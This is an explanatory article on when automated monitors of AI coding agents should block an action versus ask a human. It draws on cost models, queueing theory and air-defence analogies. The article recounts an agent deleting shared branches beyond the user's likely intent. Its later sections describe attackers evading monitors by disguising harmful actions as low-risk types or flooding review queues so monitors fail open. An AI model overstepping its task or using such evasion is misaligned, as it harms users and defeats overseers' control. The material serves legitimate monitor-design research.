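# When an Automated Monitor Should Block an Action Itself Rather Than Ask a Human

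## What can a monitor do when it sees something suspicious?

An automated monitor is a program that watches another system and judges whether each of its actions is harmful. Air defence crews, stock exchanges and network administrators have used such monitors for decades. AI companies now use them to watch AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. In each setting, the designer has to decide in advance whether the monitor stops a suspicious action itself or leaves that decision to a person.

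Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the AI company's internal log of incidents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server shared with their team. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete every branch that matched. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A monitor inspecting the command just before it ran would have the user's request and the text of the command, which don't show which branches the user meant.

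### The four responses

The monitor can allow the command, in which case the deletion goes ahead and no one is told. Nearly all of an agent's actions go ahead this way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

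The monitor can block the command without asking anyone first. The branches stay where they are, and the agent receives a refusal. A block doesn't have to end the agent's work. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer denied seven actions. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. For example, an agent blocked from deleting branches on the server could print a list of the old ones and let the user choose.

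The monitor can also hold the command until a person approves or rejects it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Manual mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, does this for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, even when nothing looks suspicious. With a monitor, only the few actions that look suspicious need to be held. The drawback of holding a command is that the agent may sit idle while the person is busy or asleep.

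Lastly, the monitor can let the command run while it alerts a person and asks what to do. The person can then try to repair the damage or stop whatever the agent does next. This protects very little against a deletion that takes under a second. It makes more sense for harm that builds up slowly, such as when an agent copies files to an outside address one at a time.

A flag is the monitor's judgement that an action looks harmful, before anyone or anything acts on that judgement. To escalate is to pass a flagged action to a person for decision, whether the action waits or keeps running. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that flag anomalies and "either halt execution or escalate to human oversight". Here "escalate" covers both waiting and running actions, but escalation saves the branches only if the command is waiting. To pause is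 to stop a whole process, such as an agent's run or a market, so that it can resume later.

Some blocks require no judgement by the monitor. A hard limit stops an action, and the person acting cannot override it. For example, a company that uses Claude Code can set a deny rule, which Anthropic says takes effect before the automated reviewer receives the action. A soft limit gives a warning that the person can dismiss, like a message on a trader's screen that an order is unusually large.

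### Before the action or after it

To block or hold an action, a monitor must be synchronous, meaning that each action it covers must pass its check before running. An asynchronous monitor reviews actions during or after execution. It can raise an alert or stop the agent's next step, but the flagged action has already begun.

OpenAI has used both designs. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that read the sessions of the company's own coding agents after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. With such a monitor, the branches are gone before the review starts. The reviewer in the Codex snapshot is synchronous, so an action it denies never runs. The layered system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) ends in a human response and is meant to let responders step in before an incident grows.

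Synchronous review delays every action it covers, so designers exempt many actions from it. Claude Code's automated reviewer skips edits to files inside the user's project, because version control keeps old copies and the user can inspect the changes later. Such exemptions leave gaps, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could do harm inside the sandbox, where their reviewer doesn't check actions. They recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside the reviewer.

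People who supervise agents divide their work in much the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that on small tasks, developers either glanced at the agent while it worked or reviewed only the final output. They noticed trouble more through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, than through steady attention. If the monitor doesn't stop a bad command, the developer may well not stop it either.

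### How a monitor can be wrong

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of monitored actions that are harmful, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the monitor flags 100 actions, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones.

The harmful action that the monitor let through is a false negative, such as a command hidden in an innocently named script that deletes a colleague's branch. The 91 harmless actions that the monitor flagged are false positives, such as deleting a branch that the user had named and asked to have deleted. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 9 out of 100, or 9%.

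Companies more often publish a false positive rate, which Anthropic defines as the fraction of benign actions that its reviewer blocks. In the invented month that rate is 91 out of 9,990, or about 0.9%. Yet 91 of the same monitor's 100 flags are wrong, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The monitor will look bad to a person who receives the alerts, because they see only the 100 flags.

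### Time, undoing and breakdown

The reaction window is the time between a flag and the last moment when someone can prevent the harm. For a deletion that is already running, it is a fraction of a second. Holding a command extends the window for as long as the command waits. The newsletter AINews describes the time between an AI system's bad decision and the resulting harm as shrinking fast, now that these systems use real tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

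Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions, sent messages and deleted data as irreversible, and work inside a sandbox or test environment as reversible. The distinction is less clear in practice. For example, a team can restore a deleted branch only if a developer still has a copy, but the command to delete it looks the same either way.

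Monitors also break, and people fail to answer. A system fails open if it then lets everything through, and fails closed if it then stops everything. A network filter that passes all traffic after a crash fails open. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code fails closed when the server that reviews actions returns no verdict, so the action is denied. In automated runs that start in Manual mode, where nobody is there to ask, it also denies any action that needs approval unless the operator has set up a rule or a program to grant it.

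An agent could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a refusal of this sort. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual for the Codex reviewer, distinguishes timeouts from explicit denials. After a timeout, the agent receives a notice that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe, whereas an explicit denial instructs it not to seek the same result by a workaround.

### The same choice in three older fields

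Air defence systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire interceptors at those they classify as hostile. Some can fire without an operator's consent, because an incoming missile may hit before a person can decide.

Stock exchanges automatically suspend trading in a share or in the whole market when prices move too far too quickly. Exchanges and brokers also set limits on single orders, so that a mistyped order or a faulty trading program does less damage.

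Intrusion prevention systems inspect the traffic on a computer network and drop packets (small units of data) that look like part of an attack. Intrusion detection systems inspect the same traffic but only raise an alert.

| Field | The action | The block | Can the monitor hold the action? | Result of a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | An incoming missile or aircraft | An interceptor | No | Destruction of a friendly or civilian aircraft |
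| Markets | An order, or a burst of trading | A rejected order, or a halt | Yes | Late or lost trades |
| Networks | A packet or a connection | A drop | Briefly, until the connection times out | Loss of harmless traffic |
| AI agents | A command or a call to another program | A denial | Yes | A retry, a detour or a stopped task |

In air defence, a mistaken block can't be undone, because an interceptor that hits the wrong aircraft kills the people on board. A trading halt or a dropped packet is an interruption, and the trader can usually trade later or the sender can send again. Interruptions can still do real harm. TechTarget's *The basics of network intrusion prevention systems* calls intrusion prevention systems "notorious for producing false positives", though much improved, and a false positive from a system that blocks cuts off legitimate traffic.

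AI agents are like markets and networks in this respect. According to Anthropic, a wrongly blocked action usually sets an agent back by a single retry, after which it tends to find another path. In Codex, a user can look up a recent denial and approve that exact action for one more attempt, which the reviewer also checks.

Air defence also differs in that nobody can pause a missile in flight while an officer thinks, so the hold is the one response of the four that isn't available. The crew must either fire at once or decide while the missile keeps coming. A designer of software monitors can very often add a hold, which gives a human time to decide.

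### Levels of automation

Researchers who study how people work with machines have a standard scale for this division of authority. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered it as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Sheridan had drawn up an earlier list of ten levels with William Verplank in 1978. In wording close to that of SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the levels run as follows:

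1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer suggests many ways to do the task.
3. The computer narrows or ranks the options.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
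8. The computer acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it judges that necessary.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

The 2000 model applies the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a monitor, the first two are normally highly automated. The dispute is about how much to automate the other two.

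Most of that dispute concerns the step from level 5, where a system acts only with consent, to level 6, where it acts unless someone vetoes. An attentive operator with plenty of time might make the same decisions at both levels. But when the operator is absent, overloaded or slow, a level 6 system goes ahead without a response, while a level 5 system does nothing. Codes for uncrewed ships make the same distinction. In a British industry code that the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces, a "directed" vessel acts only on command or with permission, while a "delegated" vessel declares what it intends to do and does it unless the operator objects within a set time. The code also allows different functions aboard one ship to have different levels.

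A monitor's level means little until one knows whether it describes the suspicious action or the block. In air defence, people usually rate the block. A weapon at level 6 launches its interceptor unless the operator objects in time. With a coding agent, it is often more natural to rate the agent's command, and a held command is at level 5 because it runs only if the user approves. Although the levels differ, the suspected harm is stopped in both cases if the person does not respond. If one rates the coding monitor's block instead, it is at level 7 when the monitor blocks the command by itself and reports the fact, and at level 4 when the monitor only raises an alert and leaves a person to stop the command.

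Researchers disagree about how much the scale helps designers. The human-factors researcher David Kaber has proposed that models of this type may not describe what operators of complex systems do, so their predictions fail to match what happens. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning welcome the suggestion that such models should also cover teamwork and trust. The level specifies what the machine does if nobody responds, but not whether an operator with ten seconds to veto will read the alert, understand it and press the button.

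## How can the choice between blocking and asking be calculated?

The ten-level scale lists ways to divide authority between a person and a machine but doesn't rank them by merit. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing by expected loss, the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Their method requires the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and how common failures are. Similar arithmetic works for choosing among the four responses to a flag.

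### The cost of each response

Suppose a monitor has flagged an agent's command. The comparison needs eight quantities, with all the costs in one unit, such as dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the flagged action is harmful |
| L | Loss if a harmful action completes |
| B | Cost of blocking a harmless action |
| R | Cost of the reviewer's time for one flag |
| D | Cost of delaying a harmless action until the reviewer answers |
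| m | Share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves |
| f | Share of harmless actions that the reviewer rejects |
| g | Share of the loss already done when the reviewer answers |

Allowing the command costs L if it is harmful and nothing otherwise:

Allow = pL

Blocking it costs B if it is harmless and nothing otherwise:

Block = (1 − p)B

Holding it always costs R. If the command is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, there is also the delay D, and a chance f that the reviewer wrongly rejects it at a cost of B. If the command is harmful, the reviewer approves it with probability m and the whole loss follows:

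Hold and ask = R + (1 − p)(D + fB) + pmL

Letting the command run while asking removes the delay. But a reviewer who recognises a harmful command now arrives late and saves only part of the loss. With probability m the reviewer misses it and the loss is L. Otherwise the loss is gL:

Let run and ask = R + (1 − p)fB + pL[m + (1 − m)g]

An action that the monitor never flags goes ahead under all four policies, with the same loss, so false negatives do not affect the comparison.

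### Which response is cheapest

Blocking beats allowing when (1 − p)B is less than pL. Adding pB to both sides gives B < p(B + L), so blocking is better whenever

p > B / (B + L)

If a wrong block does as much damage as a harmful action, the monitor should block only when harm is more likely than not. If the harmful action is 99 times worse than a wrong block, the monitor should block whenever the probability of harm is above 1%.

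For blocking against holding, moving the terms about harmless actions to one side shows that blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p)[(1 − f)B − D] < R + pmL

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents by approving harmless actions, minus the loss from making those actions wait. The right side is the reviewer's time plus the harm the reviewer lets through. If D is larger than (1 − f)B, the delay loses more than the reviewer is expected to save, so the left side is negative and blocking is better whatever p is.

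For holding against letting the action run, most of the terms cancel. The reviewer's time, the wrong rejections and the missed harm are the same either way. Holding is cheaper when (1 − p)D < p(1 − m)gL, or

p > D / [D + (1 − m)gL]

This threshold has the same form as the one for blocking over allowing, except that the delay replaces the wrong block and the preventable part of the loss replaces L. When an agent deletes a branch, g is close to 1 and holding the action is usually worth the delay. When it copies a thousand files one at a time and a reviewer answers after the tenth, g may be about 0.01, and a harmful delay could make it better to let the agent continue.

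### Two worked cases

Let p = 0.02, L = 10,000, R = 2, D = 5 and f = 0.03. An R of 2 is the cost of about three minutes of work by a reviewer paid $40 an hour.

In the first case, the loss from a wrong block is only 1, because the agent tries something else. The reviewer misses 86.4% of harmful actions, a rate taken from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The value of f is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, a rough stand-in for wrong rejections. In the second case, the loss from a wrong block is 1,000, as it might be if the block stopped an urgent repair to a shop's website, and the reviewer misses only 10% of harmful actions. All these values are illustrative, including those taken from real data.

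| Response | B = 1, m = 0.864 | B = 1,000, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 200 | 200 |
| Block | 1 | 980 |
| Hold and ask | 180 | 56 |
| Let run and ask, with g = 0.5 | 188 | 141 |

In the first case, holding costs 2 + 0.98 × 5.03 + 0.02 × 0.864 × 10,000, or about 180, of which about 173 comes from harmful actions that the reviewer approves. Blocking is clearly the best choice, although 98% of the blocks are mistakes. In the second case, holding costs 2 + 0.98 × 35 + 20, or about 56, and blocking is the worst of the four options. Letting the action run while asking would cost less than holding only if the reviewer answered before about 3% of the loss had occurred.

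The two cases differ in both B and m, so swapping their values of m helps separate the two effects. With a low B and a good reviewer, holding the action has an expected loss of 27, still far more than blocking it. With a high B and a poor reviewer, holding has an expected loss of 209, more than the 200 from allowing the action. Asking a poor reviewer can therefore be worse than allowing the action without review, since the review takes time, delays harmless work and prevents little harm.

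If the second case's costs stay fixed and p varies, allowing is best when p is below 0.4%, holding is best between 0.4% and 49%, and blocking is best above that. If the reviewer misses 86.4% instead of 10%, the range for holding shrinks to between 2.7% and 10%, so a bad reviewer is worth consulting only when the choice between allowing and blocking is close.

### Why most flags can be false

Both cases assume that only 2% of flags are correct. Even a fairly accurate monitor can easily have a rate this low when harmful actions are rare, as in the invented month of 10,000 actions.

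The standard treatment of this problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which begins with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who judge by intuition tend to commit the base-rate fallacy, which means they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is.

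In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags and a its false positive rate, then

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)a]

Axelsson applied this to a hypothetical office network with a few dozen users. Its computers write a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught them all but had a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. Reducing false alarms therefore does more to make alarms believable than improving detection. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high in tests, although the best signature-based ones, which look for known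 attack patterns, came close to his target.

His argument depends on a person having to read the alarms. He assumed one security officer with other duties, and guessed from studies of power stations and factories that operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. If the monitor blocks without asking and a wrong block leads to only a single retry, a precision of 2% may be acceptable, as in the first worked case.

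Suppose that one in 10,000 actions by AI agents is harmful, and that the monitor has a false positive rate of 0.4% and misses 17% of harmful actions, the figures Anthropic published for its automated reviewer. In a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 83 of them along with about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 83 out of roughly 4,080, or 2%.

If the agents take a million actions a day and a person spends three minutes on each flag, review takes about 204 hours a day. About 26 people would have to work full days without breaks to examine 0.4% of the agents' actions. The flags include 83 harmful actions, so even perfect reviewers would spend nearly two and a half hours for each one they stopped. Whether this is worth paying for depends on L. At a loss of 10,000 per harmful action, the review would be well worth its cost if the reviewers were good, but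 a company would probably hesitate if a typical harmful action wasted only an afternoon of someone's work.

### Why waits grow so sharply

Hiring people for exactly 204 hours of review would not be enough, because flags arrive irregularly. *Queueing Theory without Probabilities* (Shankar, 1995) illustrates this with cars passing a construction site, each taking three seconds to get through. If the cars arrive four seconds apart, none has to wait. If a pair arrives every eight seconds, with its two cars two seconds apart, the average traffic is the same but the second car in each pair has to wait.

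Queueing theory has a simple formula for a single reviewer who takes flags in order of arrival, when both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. Bestavros (2003), in *Elementary Queuing Analysis*, derives it in a set of lecture notes. If ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, then

average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If each review takes three minutes, the average flag waits 3 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 12 minutes at 80%, 27 minutes at 90%, 57 minutes at 95% and almost five hours at 99%. A reviewer who is busy half the time soon clears a burst of flags, but one who is busy 99% of the time has so little spare time that the next burst arrives before the last is cleared. At 100%, the average queue grows without limit, even though the reviewer could in principle just keep up.

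A team that shares one queue does better, because each flag goes to whoever is free first, but delays still rise sharply when the team is near full capacity. The 204 hours of daily work keep 8.5 reviewers busy around the clock. With eight on duty, the backlog grows by about 240 flags a day. With nine, the standard queueing formula for several servers gives an average wait of about five minutes, and with ten, about one minute. These figures assume that flags are equally likely at every hour. If most come during office hours, the team needs more people during those hours.

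The cost model treats D as fixed, but a longer queue means a longer delay. In the second worked case, holding an action costs 56 when the delay costs 5. If the delay costs 200, holding costs 247, and allowing the action costs less. When the action runs during the review, a longer queue increases g instead, because more of the harm happens before anyone looks. A monitor that holds everything above a fixed level of suspicion may therefore be right when the queue is short but wrong when it grows, even with the same flags and reviewers.

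### Classifiers that decline to decide

Statisticians have long studied a simpler version of this choice, in which a classifier can either label a case or leave it to a person. Leaving it to a person is called the "reject option". Chow derived the optimal rule for when to use it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

His rule is a special case of the cost model. Suppose a missed harm and a wrong block each cost 1, and a reviewer who never errs and causes no delay costs c. The expected cost is then p for allowing, 1 − p for blocking and c for asking. Asking has the lowest expected cost when p lies between c and 1 − c. If c is above one half, no such range exists and the classifier should always decide for itself. The range from 0.4% to 49% in the second worked case is the same kind of band, but it is lopsided because L is ten times B.

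*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires only determining which side of a threshold the probability lies on. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A monitor that can reliably sort actions into three bins could therefore follow Chow's rule without estimating p precisely.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to decide. In ambiguity rejection, the available information doesn't settle the answer, or the classifier is too simple to capture the pattern. For example, if a user asks for old branches to be cleaned up, more training won't enable the monitor to work out which branches the user meant. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data for the classifier's judgement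 to be reliable. A monitor may assign a low p to a command from an unfamiliar tool only because it has never encountered a harmful one. Asking a person is sensible there too, but the cost formula wouldn't lead to that choice, because it treats the low p as reliable.

### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal and does not account for how good the expert is. Learning-to-defer methods, which began with papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, train a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to a human expert.

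*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a simple threshold for when a junior AI agent should pass its work to a senior one, taking into account the senior's reliability. When the junior has no steps left that carry a penalty, it should escalate if its confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the senior gets the task right, γ is the penalty for escalating and L is the loss from an error. For example, if the senior is right 90% of the time, the loss from an error is 100 and the penalty for escalating is 5, the junior should escalate below 85% confidence. If the senior is right only 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 55%.

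Searching for an answer sometimes takes less effort than asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that needs a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then submit the question. If searching takes little enough effort, the agent should continue while it waits for an answer. Similarly, a monitor could check who created a branch before asking anyone about its deletion.

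Work on crowded review queues began in content moderation, where software decides which posts to remove and which to send to human moderators. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds for expected harm, keeping posts below the lower one, removing posts above the upper one and reviewing the rest. The paper identifies two faults in this practice. First, platforms consider only a post's average expected harm, so they can waste reviewers' time on borderline posts whose harm is easy to predict and fail to review types of post whose harm varies widely. Second, the thresholds don't change with the current number of posts and reviewers.

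An alternative method sends a post for review when the loss that a review could prevent is larger than the estimated loss from lengthening the queue. It uses the number of similar posts already waiting as that estimate, so as the queue grows, a post must have more at stake to be sent for review.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. They prove that the best policy compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the marginal loss from one more review, which includes the delay to later questions. The resulting threshold for asking an expert depends on the backlog and the time remaining. They used mathematical and medical questions to test a version that learns the model's accuracy as it runs. Taking account of the queue made no difference when experts cleared each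 question before the next one arrived, but it reduced losses substantially when they were slower.

The last two models both assume that the expert's verdict is correct, which amounts to setting m and f to zero. That looks optimistic given the first worked case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting human accuracy vary with the work done so far, and keeps the human's share of cases between a lower and an upper limit. When a reviewer tires, an extra flag makes later mistakes more likely, in addition to taking the reviewer's time and lengthening the queue.

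### When the harm probability is unknown

The 2% precision in the agent example depends on a guess that one action in 10,000 is harmful. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the same monitor has a precision of 17%. If it is one in 100,000, the precision is 0.2%. With the losses assumed in the second worked case, the best response changes from holding to allowing somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. With those assumed in the first, blocking remains best throughout that range, and harmful actions would have to be rarer than about one in two million before allowing the flagged ones became better. A designer who doesn't know the base rate therefore has a good reason to make sure wrong blocks do little damage, because the best response then hardly depends on that rate.

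The monitor's past cases give a skewed estimate of p because only reviewed cases get a verdict. Nobody learns for certain what a blocked action would have done, and harm from an allowed action may go unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues point out that if a system gets a few good results by chance on one type of case, it may stop sending that type for review and never receive the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

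Another possibility is to ask a language model how sure it is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and several open-weight ones, on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals. Each model predicted the human's decision, then either acted on its prediction or escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Some acted on predictions that were barely better than a coin toss, while others escalated most cases even at 90% accuracy.

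Training fixed part of this problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a small model to write out the expected-cost calculation before choosing, and it then chose correctly in essentially every test, including tests on a type of decision it hadn't been trained on. But the prompts in those tests stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the prompts left that figure out, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

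Errors in p also affect which threshold is best. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A monitor might use one threshold for deletions and another for uploads, each based on its past mistakes with that type of action.

### When the loss is catastrophic

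The formula is also hard to use when L is enormous. With B = 1,000 and L = 1 billion, the threshold for blocking over allowing is a probability of one in a million. No monitor is likely to estimate probabilities that small reliably, and the estimate of L may itself be wrong by a factor of ten, so the answer depends on the product of two very uncertain numbers.

Designers often use a fixed rule for such cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person before every irreversible action, however confident the agent is, and before any action over a spending limit. Anthropic instead designed its automated reviewer never to approve actions it classes as "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

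Holding an action for review leaves an expected loss of pmL, which can be large even with a good reviewer if L is catastrophic. With p = 0.02, m = 0.1 and L = 1 billion, the expected loss is 2 million from holding and 980 from blocking. A flat prohibition is better in this case, provided that wrong blocks do little harm. If a wrong block could also be catastrophic, asking a person may be better, but only if there is time and the person is likely to know better than the monitor.

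### When an opponent adapts

Finally, the model treats p, m and the monitor's error rates as fixed, but an attacker can change them. If a monitor allows every type of action with a p below 0.4%, an attacker has a reason to disguise harmful actions as one of those types, which raises that type's p. In the tests that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. He also expected attackers to buy commercial detectors, study their rules and vary their methods. Defenders can adapt as well. Anthropic strengthened its automated reviewer after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared a set of successful attacks on it. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, using a second set that Anthropic never saw. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the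 improvement wasn't limited to the attacks that Apollo had shared.

An attacker can also target the reviewers. Axelsson mentions advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. With nine reviewers on duty in the earlier example, an attacker who could trigger about 240 extra harmless flags a day would use up all their spare capacity. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system gives the AI's answer without review when the queue is full. That is harmless enough for a homework question, but a monitor that did the same would fail open, and an attacker could fill the queue and then act. Blocking flagged actions when the queue is full prevents this, but the attacker can then flood the queue to stop legitimate work.

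## When do air defence systems fire without asking?

Air defence crews can't delay an incoming missile, so they have to settle in advance who or what will decide in the last few seconds whether to fire. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can pick a target and fire on their own under human supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the American ones. Whether each of these fires without asking depends on its mode.

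Each system follows the same steps in an engagement. A radar detects an object and builds a track, a record of the object's position, course and speed. A person or a computer classifies the track as friendly, hostile or unknown and decides whether to fire. After the weapon fires, the radar shows whether the target is still coming. Computers detect and track objects in every mode, and the modes differ mainly in whether a person or a computer does the other steps.

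| System and mode | What the computer does | What a person must do before each shot |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Classifies the track and recommends firing | Fire the gun |
| Phalanx, automatic | Everything, including the check for a kill | Nothing |
| Aegis, manual | Detects and tracks | Choose the target, prepare the shot and fire |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decide and fire |
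| Aegis, Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a positive action to fire |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Everything, if the launch key is on | Nothing |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies the track and prepares the shot | Authorise the shot |
| Patriot, automatic | Everything | Nothing |

### Phalanx and the last few seconds

Phalanx is a rapid-fire 20 mm gun with its own radar, and many warships carry it as their last defence against missiles. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a US Navy article, describes such guns as built to respond automatically, faster than humans can react.

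In automatic mode, Phalanx fires at a track that is approaching the ship, is able to hit it, and is moving at a speed between a lower and an upper limit. It doesn't check for the identification code that friendly aircraft transmit, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could meet all three conditions. The crew therefore has to keep friendly aircraft clear or keep the gun out of automatic mode. An operator can also stop the gun with a hold-fire control.

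The time that operator has depends on the missile's speed. Suppose the gun's radar picks up a missile skimming the sea 8 kilometres away, and the computer needs 4 seconds to track and classify it. The first rounds should meet the missile 1.5 kilometres from the ship, and they take 1.5 seconds to get there. These illustrative numbers give the following timelines for a missile flying just below the speed of sound and one flying at about three times that speed.

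| Seconds after detection | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Computer finishes classifying the track | 4 | 4 |
| Gun has to open fire | 20 | 5 |
| First rounds meet the missile | 22 | 6.5 |
| Missile hits the ship | 27 | 8 |

The operator has 16 seconds between the classification and the moment to fire against the slower missile, which is enough to look at a display and press a button, but only one second against the faster one.

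These times are the same whether the operator has to approve the shot or object to it, but only automatic mode fires if the operator doesn't respond. With only one second available, manual mode is close to useless. The hold-fire control can't realistically prevent the first burst, but it can still cut the burst short or keep the gun from turning to another target.

A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 25 kilometres, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. The slower missile covers that distance in 84 seconds and the faster one in 25. A better-placed sensor, such as a radar on a helicopter, would detect the missile sooner and give the crew more time.

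### Aegis and rules written months ahead

Aegis is the computer system that connects a warship's main radar to its missiles. Its crew can set a different degree of automation for each type of threat with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about tracks. According to *Trust in the Machine*, a US Navy commander's study of military AI (Montgomery, 2019), the rules can refer to a track's position, altitude, course, speed and identity, its reply to a request for a friendly code, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. For example, one rule might put Aegis in Auto-Special for any fast, low track heading for the ship that gives no friendly reply, while another keeps aircraft in Auto SM.

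Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes how crews prepare these rules. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts writing them months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region. The captain approves them, and only the captain, or the officer on watch if the captain has delegated that power in writing, can switch them on. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules on real traffic in the area, with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything there would trigger a rule.

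No voltage can reach the launchers, whatever the software does, unless an officer has turned a physical key to green. Switching on the rules takes seconds. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre when Scharre visited, said he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no rules active but a full set tested and ready.

Galluch's sailors demonstrated each mode in a simulator. In manual mode, they launched a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, with the rules already active, the missiles launched a few seconds after the officer turned the key.

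Suppose a manual launch took 50 seconds, a Semi-Auto launch 20 and an Auto-Special launch 5. The slower of the two missiles above comes over the horizon 84 seconds before impact, so a manual launch leaves the interceptor 34 seconds to reach it. The faster one hits after 25 seconds, halfway through the manual procedure. A Semi-Auto launch would leave the interceptor 5 seconds to climb out of its launcher, turn and reach the missile, which is probably not enough. Only Auto-Special, which would leave 20 seconds, gives a reasonable margin.

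Besides being fast, the mode helps crews handle many threats at once. Galluch thought that manual control worked well against one or two threats. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and shooting at patrol boats when several cruise missiles arrive from different directions. Crews therefore prepare one group of rules for when they have time to examine each track, and another for saturation, when there are more threats than they can handle. They can activate the whole saturation group with a single button.

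### Patriot and the difference between missiles and aircraft

Patriot is the US Army's mobile, ground-based air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nearly autonomous system made sense there because holding fire to avoid a wrong shot might have allowed a nuclear explosion.

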